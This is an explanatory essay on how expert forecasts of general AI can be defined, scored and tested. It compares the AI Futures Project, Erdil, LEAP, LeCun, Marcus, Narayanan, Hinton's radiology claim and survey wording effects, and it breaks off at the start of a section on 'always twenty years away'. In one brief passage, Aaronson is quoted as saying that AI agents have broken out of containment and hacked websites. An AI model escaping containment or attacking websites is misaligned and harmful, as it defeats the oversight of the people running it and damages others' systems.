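# Testing expert forecasts of general AI, and why disagreement about them lasts

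## What has been forecast, and what counts as a test

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers have forecast its arrival since the 1950s. They still disagree about the date by decades, although they use the same systems and read the same results, and some think present methods will never produce it. To judge which forecasts deserve belief, we need to know what each forecaster claimed and what could show the claim to be wrong.

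As of late 2026, forecast dates for general AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, gives 2050 for AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

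These are forecasts of three different things. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than keep only the world's best human researchers, working without AI. "Full automation", on an ordinary reading, covers far more than one profession and includes physical work. The LEAP question is whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, under a definition that covers only non-physical jobs. A person could expect automated AI research in 2027 and full automation in 2040 without contradiction. The LEAP experts also answered in April and May 2026, half a year before the other two forecasts were made.

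Some of the disagreement remains after accounting for differences in definition. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and no choice of definition makes that forecast close to one with a median of 2050.

### The camps in late 2026

The short-timeline camp thinks general AI is likely within a few years. Its most explicit members are the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who in November 2026 moved their forecasts to earlier dates. They expect AI to take over AI research, and progress to speed up once it does. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, told Erdil that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, but might come in 2028 or 2029.

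The heads of the large laboratories belong to the same camp but make less precise forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027* that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Their forecast window, the period within which AGI is supposed to arrive, would therefore close around 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* said that the leaders had not clearly defined what they were predicting and had an obvious motive to impress investors, but credited them with the best view of the next generation of systems. This autumn their public dispute with the sceptics has been about danger. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded".

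LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and now runs AMI Labs, belongs to the long-timeline camp, which expects general AI to take decades or to need methods that nobody has yet found. Speaking in Seoul in October, he said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict what an action will lead to (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He made an exception for mathematics and software. Outside those two areas, he said, today's AI replays knowledge that people have already gathered, and no superhuman AI will appear all at once because progress comes gradually in many fields (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

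LeCun backs this with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 set out in late November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word), or about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to about 100 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. This claim is about a training method. It sets no date and doesn't cover models trained on video as well as text.

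Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, shares the doubt about language models. At a technology summit in Dubai in December, he said that AGI will not arrive in 2027 because present systems lack reliability and deep comprehension (Anadolu Ajansı, *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*). He was less categorical in October, when OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of proof-checking software that doesn't carry over to anything else. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

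Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and his co-author Sayash Kapoor are harder to classify. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI to electricity. They expect its effects to be profound but slow, because people, firms and laws have to change before a new capability does much to the economy. This view doesn't depend on any limit to what AI can do, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough tomorrow would change the case for it. They expect the world in 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025", and they decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. They also doubt that people would necessarily know, even afterward, that AGI had been built.

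In a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) attached a condition to this position, which might otherwise look designed to escape testing. The framework holds unless a discontinuity intervenes, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. He gave the talk before the autumn's mathematical results and before the AI Futures Project announced its new dates.

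### A forecast is a spread over dates

Careful forecasters spread 100% of probability over the possible dates, leaving some for "never", instead of predicting a single year. The median is the date by which the probabilities, added up from the present onward, reach 50%. It is only one point on a curve, so two people can agree on it while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation leaves out the roughly 20% chance he gives to an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning a runaway improvement that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. (In the conversation he said 10 to 20% over the next three years.) A reader who saw only the median might think he expected a quiet decade. Kokotajlo gives the same event more than 50%. He expects superintelligence next year, thirteen years before Erdil's median for full automation, but their probabilities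 for the near-term explosion that worries them both differ by a factor of only about two and a half. Patel, who had expected a debate, reports that neither man thought the gap was huge.

A forecast's most likely single year can also differ from its median. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. This happens when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 85% chance that it is wrong. Several newspapers wrote as though the authors had been confident of 2027. The AI Futures Project corrected them in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and added that it could not confidently predict any specific year.

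The LEAP date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The institute asked its panel how probable it is that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and when they will agree if they do. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s. This is rough, because multiplying the medians of two sets of answers is not the same as multiplying each expert's own pair. But 2050 is probably several years too early if one reads it as the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving.

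The table compares these forecasts with one from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. 80,000 Hours reports the Metaculus forecast as of February 2026.

| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil in Patel, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI above any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
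| Erdil in Patel, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Metaculus in 80,000 Hours, February 2026 | AGI by a four-part definition that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 (after multiplying by 0.8) |

### Marking a forecast right or wrong

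Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Forecasters call this resolution, and the written rules for it, including who judges and when, are the resolution criteria. The forecast "an intelligence explosion before 2029" sets a deadline but doesn't name a judge. Two honest people could look at the same AI systems on 1 January 2029 and disagree about whether one had occurred.

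Suppose they do agree. The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Erdil's probability is 20%. Kokotajlo's is "more than 50%", so this example assumes 60%. If no explosion comes before 2029, Erdil scores 0.2² = 0.04 and Kokotajlo scores 0.6² = 0.36. If one does come, Erdil scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and Kokotajlo scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

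Squaring the error makes honesty a forecaster's best strategy. Suppose Erdil believed 20% but announced 5% to look decisive. He should then expect a score of 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05², or about 0.18, which is worse than the 0.16 he should expect from announcing 20%. In general, a forecaster who believes p and announces q should expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the second term is zero only when q equals p.

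We can learn very little about a forecaster from one score, however. If the predicted event doesn't happen before 2029, a forecaster who gave it a 60% chance was not necessarily wrong, since four in ten such predictions should fail. To judge forecasters, we need to know their calibration, meaning whether the things they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Measuring that takes at least dozens of settled questions, and general AI provides only one, which is still unsettled. Evidence of calibration therefore has to come from forecasts on other subjects. The LEAP survey also includes superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Their answers were close to the experts', at 80% and 2047. The reviewer at 80,000 Hours doubts that skill at forecasting current events carries over to something so distant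 and new, and it is hard to see how anyone could check this in advance.

Scores measure how well forecasters perform. A reader who mostly wants to know which view to believe needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one view than under another. With the same numbers, the probability of no explosion by 2029 is 80% on Erdil's view and 40% on Kokotajlo's, a ratio of 2. The reader multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio, so someone who began with even odds between the two views would end at 2 to 1 for Erdil's, or 67%. If the explosion came by then, the ratio would be 60 to 20, and the same reader would move from even odds to 3 to 1 for Kokotajlo's, or 75%.

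Those are modest shifts. Both forecasters are well informed, and they have stated probabilities on the question that divides them most, with a deadline only two years away. Yet if nothing happened by then, a neutral reader would still give the view that did worse a one-in-three chance. The ratio is small because the two probabilities are fairly close. An observation is evidence for one view over another only to the extent that their holders would have given it different odds beforehand, so a result that both camps expected, however impressive, doesn't help decide between them.

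Most public claims about general AI are much harder to test. Suppose an expert says in December 2026 that it will come "within 5 to 20 years". Strictly, the claim is wrong if general AI arrives before December 2031. But most listeners hear "within 20 years", and nothing can refute that until December 2046. The expert also doesn't say how sure they are. If they had a probability of 70% in mind, they were allowing a 30% chance that general AI would not arrive by December 2046.

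Readers cannot wait that long. Lifland and colleagues want governments and companies to pause frontier development or slow it substantially now, because on their dates there may be a year left. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on how people deploy AI and worry less about how fast its capabilities grow. A government that waits to see who was right is in effect choosing between these policies. The reviewer at 80,000 Hours compares the position to that of a passenger who hears from 30% of the experts that the aeroplane will explode and from 70% that it won't, and argues that the lack of a consensus is no reason to board. The comparison is a little too convenient, since a passenger who stays on the ground loses only an afternoon, while a society that halts a technology for a decade on a mistaken forecast could lose a great deal. But it is right that the decision has to be made before anyone knows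 which experts were correct, since a forecast of "5 to 20 years" cannot be fully marked until 2046.

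## Turning a prediction into a question that can be settled

A remark such as "general AI within 5 to 20 years" is too vague to judge reliably. To make it answerable, a forecaster has to specify six things, preferably in order.

1. The ability: what the machine must do. "Detects tumours on mammograms" will serve. "Understands medicine" won't, because two people can watch the same machine and disagree about whether it does.
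2. The threshold: how well, how reliably, at what cost, and compared with whom.
3. The date by which it must happen.
4. The probability. This has to wait for the ability, the threshold and the date, since changing any of them changes the number.
5. The judge: a person, a panel or a published set of figures, with a substitute in case the judge dies or the figures stop appearing.
6. The conditions that void the forecast. A void forecast gets no score, just as a bookmaker returns the stakes when rain stops a match.

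A numerical threshold can make a forecast informative even when it fails. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with forecasts for the next twelve months, and his team marks them a year later. The 2025 report predicted that a major retailer would take more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents while advertising spending on such agents reached $5 billion. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) marks this as a miss because the team could establish neither figure. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that agents did buy things, so someone could have called the forecast a success if it had not included numbers. The numbers let readers see that agent shopping exists but is still small.

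The same scorecard shows why someone other than the forecaster should judge the result. The team had earlier forecast that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. They counted this as a hit on the grounds that an older song had "already" done it and another had reached number 27 in Germany, but an outside judge might well have disagreed.

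### Hinton and the radiologists

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans. He said it was completely obvious that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

That is career advice followed by a forecast about machine performance, and the two need to be scored separately.

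The performance forecast has two deadlines, autumn 2021 and autumn 2026. "Completely obvious" sounds like 95% or more, but Hinton immediately doubled the deadline, so he was presumably less sure of the earlier date. The ability he predicted is unclear. Doing better than radiologists could mean doing better at finding tumours on a mammogram, or at the whole job, which includes advising on which scan to order, comparing it with older ones, taking biopsies and talking to surgeons. Hinton also didn't specify a threshold, a judge or the conditions that would void the forecast.

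If by "better" Hinton meant better at reading one kind of image, his five-year forecast was arguably right. By 2020, Google researchers had a system that beat six radiologists at reading mammograms in a test. If he meant better at the whole job, the forecast failed. At 95% confidence, the Brier score is 0.05² = 0.0025 for a hit and 0.95² ≈ 0.90 for a miss, so his score is close to either the best or the worst possible, depending on which he meant. The ten-year version has just expired, and it has the same ambiguity.

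Advice can't be true or false, but this advice depended on an unstated forecast that hospitals would need far fewer radiologists by the time new trainees qualified. American doctors spend about five years training in radiology after medical school, so those who began in 2016 were looking for work around 2021, and they found it. In 2025 American programmes offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed over 50% more radiologists than in 2016, while using a great deal of AI. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

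So the advice was bad even if the forecast about images was roughly right. For better image reading to put radiologists out of work, hospitals would also have had to buy the software, regulators and insurers would have had to accept readings without a doctor's signature, and the number of scans would have had to stop growing. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, lists the episode as "Radiologists obsolete" and grades it a miss. That grade is reasonable for the advice, but the label "obsolete" combines the advice with the forecast about images.

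A version that a stranger could have marked right or wrong might read: "There is an 80% probability that, by 31 October 2021, in a trial at five or more hospitals, software on sale to the public will find more cancers on screening mammograms than the average specialist, with no more false alarms. The trial's published results will settle the question. The question is void if nobody completes such a trial." If a missing trial counted as "no" instead, the forecaster would be betting partly on whether hospital administrators would run one.

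### Four ways to decide that AGI exists

General AI is much harder to pin down than mammograms, and forecasters have tried at least four ways of settling when it has arrived.

The most elaborate question comes from LEAP, the expert panel whose median date is 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute told panelists to count a system as AGI if it is commercially available and can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The human standard is performance in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs with help from AI. For this question, AGI arrives when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

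This definition comes close to what most people mean by general AI, and it excludes a laboratory prototype that is very expensive to run. The word "every" makes it strict, so AI that surpassed 90% of lawyers and programmers but only 80% of psychotherapists would not count as AGI. Nobody is likely to test a system against every occupation, so panelists would be voting on an impression. The question also runs to 2100, but the institute announced LEAP as a three-year project with monthly rounds through 2028, so someone will have to keep the panel going or replace it.

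Even careful question-writers can define the same term inconsistently. A footnote to the same results describes AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but doing so on "the vast majority" of tasks is easier than on 90% of them in every occupation. Anyone who quotes the 2050 date with the footnote's definition is therefore applying it to a different event from the one that was forecast.

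One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts in the field put it at 9%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* A single email to Bostrom, who has thought about the subject for decades, could settle the question, but his answer would depend on his definition of AGI, which he is free to change, and on his willingness to give a plain yes. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2028 but also expected Bostrom to hedge could honestly have answered 5%. The ninefold gap between the two groups may therefore reflect different views of AI or different views of Bostrom, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

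The Metaculus question behind the forecast of 2033 uses a list of tests instead of a judge's opinion. A single system has to pass a long Turing test (a conversation in which expert questioners try to tell it from a human), assemble a model car from instructions, score highly on a broad exam and solve programming problems of the kind employers set in interviews. Strangers can agree on whether a system has passed an exam, but the list reflects an opinion from around 2020 about what was hard for AI. Leading models have since made the exam and the programming problems look easy, so the model car and the Turing test remain. The date recorded for "AGI" could now depend on whether anyone bothers to run the model car test.

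The last of the nine forecasts in Benaich's 2026 report reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight describe events, such as a theft of the complete weights of a leading model, but this one has no definition, probability or judge. Lee says it can't be scored, and expects that in a year some people will say AGI has arrived and others that it is far off, with no way to prove either wrong. In its defence, he suggests that the line may be more of a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement, and that leaving AGI undefined might even be the honest course, since any definition goes a long way toward deciding the date. He is right about the effect of definitions, but that is a reason to publish several, with a probability for each. Without a stated definition, each reader can supply their own and then credit or blame Benaich for it.

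The closer a question comes to what people care about, the more its answer depends on judgment. LEAP also asked a question that takes very little judgment to settle: how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time on a test run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Panelists got feedback within weeks, but on a much narrower question than AGI.

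### When the panel forecasts its own vote

Settling questions by a vote has already caused public confusion once, when a predicted share of votes was reported as a probability. In its first round, in summer 2025, LEAP described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, after slow, moderate or rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. In November the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

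Outside readers objected for two reasons. The phrase "best match" had been left out, which matters because a world could fall well short of the rapid scenario and still resemble it more than the others. More seriously, a share of votes isn't a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win.

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote for it if it happens, and 15% to vote for it even if it doesn't. There are then three numbers she might write down:

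- her own probability of rapid progress, which is 20%
- the vote share she should expect on average, which is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 15 = 30%
- the most likely vote share, which is 15%

The institute scored answers by squared error, so 30% was the best reply. We don't know how many panelists worked this out. At least one, a superforecaster, later said he had simply given his own probability.

By early December the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The answers are still ambiguous, since nobody knows which question each person had in mind.

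People may well disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, so the institute asked about a vote, which would provide an agreed outcome for scoring forecasts. The question also lets a panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened predict separately what everyone else will say. These are good reasons to include it, but readers mostly want to know what experts expect of AI, and that requires asking them directly as well.

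Critics also disliked that respondents could choose nothing slower than the slow scenario. In it, AI already handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covered slower worlds too, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. That reply should worry anyone who writes forecasting questions, because it means experts disagreed about whether the same paragraph described the future or the present.

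The AGI question from spring 2026 mostly avoids this problem because the institute asked for the probability that a majority would agree, but each answer is still partly a forecast of how the panel will judge.

### All tasks, all occupations

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, found that changing the wording of a question moved forecasts by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the field's leading venues. They asked some when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable.

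| Event | Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation fully automatable | 2023 | 2037 | 2116 |
| Machines better at every task | 2022 | – | 2060 |
| Every occupation fully automatable | 2022 | – | 2164 |

In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for machines doing every task was 69 years earlier than the median for machines doing every job. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. If anything, "every task" should come later, because it includes things that nobody does for a living. The size of the gap surprised Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so a difference between the groups of researchers is unlikely to explain it.

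*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains the later date by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey did not ask about deployment. The published version of the survey paper refers to occupations becoming "fully automatable", and the questionnaire told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some may have considered adoption anyway. Or "occupation" may have made respondents picture a particular surgeon or teacher, including the awkward parts of the working day, while "task" suggested something tidier. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

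Whatever the cause, a single median from this survey is a poor summary of what researchers believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and gets a median of 2073. It also presents evidence that other writers have quoted the earlier, "tasks" date far more often. The combined figure is fairer to quote if one must give a single date, but it averages two contradictory answers and could be 2073 even if few respondents believed in that date.

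How much forecasts shift between surveys also depends on the wording of the question. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for the question about tasks and 48 years earlier for the one about occupations. AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The "sooner" in that title is informative only if it compares answers to the same question.

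### Thresholds that move

When a machine reaches the threshold a forecaster had set for an ability, people often decide that the test was bad.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* in September 2026, shortly after an OpenAI model, building on human work, had helped to settle the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. He recalls that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on the warning signs of dangerous AI: agents would break out of containment and hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematical problems. They would have told him to wake them up when that happened. It has happened, and Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people claim that nobody ever doubted AI could do this and name some new feat that would really change their minds.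 As a check, he proposes imagining that the news had been sent back to 2006 and asking what one would have made of it then.

It is a good check, and Aaronson applies it to himself, admitting that he was wrong about AI. It is weaker as a record of forecasts, because he is reconstructing what people would have said, without names, dates or probabilities. The remark was also about when to start worrying, so someone could accept it and still deny that AI meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

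Sceptics can reasonably reply that a passed test may turn out not to have needed general ability. The standard example is chess. Many people thought that playing it at the highest level would take something like human intelligence, until a machine did it largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which showed that it didn't. Marcus makes the same kind of argument when he suggests that OpenAI's October mathematics might rest on a clever use of proof-checking software. Such doubts divide forecasters who agree about test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that a person can have long timelines without expecting slow improvement on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability, and gives this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland.

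After a machine passes any test, a sceptic can reply that the test didn't require general ability after all. Suppose a sceptic said in 2016 that a machine without general ability had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem by now, while a machine with it had a 50% chance. If a machine then solves one, the result favours general ability by 10 to 1. The sceptic may decide that the 5% was a mistake, and may be right, but has then admitted to misjudging what narrow systems can do and ought to be less confident about the next such judgment. If the sceptic names that next test in advance, with a probability, others can tell whether the sceptic is learning from the mistake or just changing the test after each result.

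People who believe in short timelines also move thresholds, usually by lowering them. Aaronson writes in the same post that the Singularity "has already started" but is "wildly unevenly distributed", and that he still unloads his own dishwasher. "Singularity" used to mean a change so sudden and complete that nobody could predict what came after it. The one Aaronson describes is milder, and so easier to have predicted.

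Forecasters can make their record harder to check by changing which milestone they headline, even if they don't move any threshold. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave dates for an automated coder, which Lee describes as AI able to take over an AI laboratory's coding from people. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The November announcement gave a date of 2027 for a different milestone, the superhuman AI researcher.

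Kokotajlo's forecast changed more than the headlines suggest. His date came forward by only about a year, but the milestone also switched from replacing coders to replacing researchers, which is harder. The change should be measured against his own earlier forecast for the same milestone, which Lifland and colleagues provide: as recently as August, Kokotajlo gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If the group had switched to an easier milestone instead, the same headlines would have suggested a revision where there was none. There can be good reasons to switch, since a milestone that mattered in April may be nearly past by November, but forecasters should keep answering the old question until it is settled.

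### "Absent a deliberate slowdown"

The November forecast is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The AI Impacts surveys assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and LEAP's 2050 forecast assumes that the panel agrees on AGI before 2100.

Conditions like these are reasonable. Lifland and his co-authors know more about AI research than about what Congress or the Chinese government will do, and the condition lets them forecast the part they have studied. They are also campaigning for a slowdown. If they persuade people, AI will arrive later than they forecast, and it would be wrong to count that against them.

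Suppose a forecast says that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. If none arrives by the end of that year, somebody has to decide whether there was a slowdown, and whether it was deliberate and substantial. Some event will almost always seem to qualify, such as a new licensing law, a company holding back a model for three months of safety tests, or a court case that delayed a data centre. Without a rule written beforehand, the forecaster can cite any of these, and no result would count as a miss.

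Forecasters also make this plea only for predictions that failed. Suppose a forecaster makes twenty predictions at 60%, and nine of them, or 45%, come true. If the forecaster then has five of the eleven failures excused because of a slowdown, nine of the remaining fifteen predictions came true. That is exactly 60%, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated.

A usable condition refers to something an outsider can look up. A forecaster could write, "Void if, for at least six months before the end of 2027, a law or treaty bars the three largest American AI companies from training models with more computing power than they used in 2026." Under this condition, a company's own safety delay would not void the forecast. A forecaster who wanted such delays to count could include them, as long as they did so in advance. The condition should also apply whether or not the forecast comes true, so that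 a success during a ban is void as well.

The forecaster can also publish an unconditional probability. Suppose they give a 60% chance of success without a slowdown, a 30% chance that a slowdown happens, and a 20% chance of success if it does. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%. A judge can score that figure on 1 January 2028 without ruling on whether anyone slowed down, but must still decide whether the superhuman researcher exists.

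## How much a year without general AI tells us

When a year ends without general AI, people who expected it later gain some credibility relative to those who expected it sooner. The shift is usually small, and the likelihood ratio measures its size.

### Two constant hazards

The yearly hazard is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose for now that one forecaster thinks the hazard for general AI is 10%, another thinks it is 2%, and neither expects it to change. Their median forecasts for its arrival are about 7 and 34 years away, so most people would say they hold opposing views.

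A year without general AI had a probability of 90% on the first view and 98% on the second, slower one. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, so a reader who started with even odds between the two should give the slower view 52% after one such year. The ratios for successive years multiply. After ten years without general AI, the ratio is (0.98/0.90)¹⁰, or about 2.3 to 1, and the reader should give the slower view 70%. It takes about 27 years to reach a ratio of 10 to 1, which would raise that to 91%.

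The arrival of general AI wouldn't settle much either. If it comes in year ten, the faster forecaster had given that year a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 3.9%, and the slower one 0.98⁹ × 0.02, or 1.7%. That favours the faster view by about 2.3 to 1, which matches the figure for ten years without general AI only by coincidence. Arrival in the first year would have favoured the faster view by 5 to 1, but the ratio falls with each later year because the empty years beforehand count against that view. Arrival in year 20 would favour neither forecaster, and arrival in year 25 would favour the slower one by about 1.5 to 1, even though that is nine years before the slower forecaster's median.

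### The probability inside the window

Forecasters who put most of their probability on one side of a deadline are much easier to test. Suppose one person gives general AI an 80% chance of arriving in the next ten years and another gives it 20%. The outcome will favor the first person's forecast by 4 to 1 if general AI arrives, and the second's by the same ratio if it doesn't. Either way, a reader who started out neutral will end the decade 80% confident in one of the two forecasts.

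If one person gives a probability of a that general AI will arrive within the window and another gives b, arrival favours the first by a/b and non-arrival favours the second by (1 − b)/(1 − a). A missed deadline can therefore never count against the first person by more than 1/(1 − a), even if the second thought general AI impossible (b = 0). That limit is 2 to 1 for someone who said 50% and 10 to 1 for someone who said 90%.

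How well a period without general AI tests a disagreement depends on the probabilities the two forecasters gave to its arrival in that period, and the distance between their medians is a poor guide to this. If one forecaster has a median of 2060 and gives a 12% chance of general AI in the next decade, and another has a median of 2150 and gives 10%, a decade without it favours the second by only 1.02 to 1, although their medians are ninety years apart. Two forecasters with the same median of 2032 can disagree in a way that is much easier to test. If one gives a 95% chance of general AI by the end of 2033, and the other has a long tail of late dates and gives 55%, its absence at the end of 2033 favours the second by 45 to 5, or 9 to 1.

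Most published forecasts give similar probabilities for the next few years. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) overlaid three experts' 2023 forecasts for the automation of remote work and found a great deal of overlap despite very different medians. He also divided one of Kokotajlo's more recent forecasts by American presidential term, which gave a 28% chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Ord's own median for transformative AI, a similar but not identical event, is 2038, and he gives it about a 10% chance in the first three years. If neither event has happened by January 2029, an outcome to which Ord gave about 90% and Kokotajlo 72%, the odds shift toward Ord's forecast by a factor of only 0.90/0.72, or 1.25.

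Two people who know the AI companies well have given probabilities for a more specific event, the full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives it more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave it about 26% this spring in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Amodei, also of Anthropic, has made a bolder claim. Ord quotes him as saying in early 2025 that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". The table represents this as a 95% probability and compares it with an imaginary rival's 50%.

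| Forecasters | Deadline | Probabilities | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Ord, in *Broad Timelines* | January 2029 | 28% and 10% | 2.8 to 1 for Kokotajlo | 1.25 to 1 for Ord |
| Clark, in X-Risk Daily, and Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | End of 2028 | 60% and 26% | 2.3 to 1 for Clark | 1.9 to 1 for Greenblatt |
| Amodei, in *Broad Timelines*, and an imaginary rival | End of 2030 | 95% and 50% | 1.9 to 1 for Amodei | 10 to 1 for the rival |

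Amodei has taken by far the largest risk and gains the least if he is right. This is normal when a confident forecast is compared with one that gives about even odds.

Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, an earlier deadline that is only months away. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance at around 6%. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all but wished it had been more precise. Anthropic didn't attach a probability to its prediction, so we can't say exactly how strongly a missed deadline would favour Greenblatt's forecast. If Anthropic meant 50%, the ratio would be 0.94/0.50, or 1.9 to 1. If it meant 90%, the ratio would be 0.94/0.10, or 9.4 to 1.

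### Always twenty years away

Sceptics often say that general AI has always been twenty years away, and forecasters have indeed tended to name dates 15 to 25 years ahead. This seems to refute their forecasts, since someone who predicted 2010 in 1990 and 2030 in 2010 appears to have learned nothing in between.

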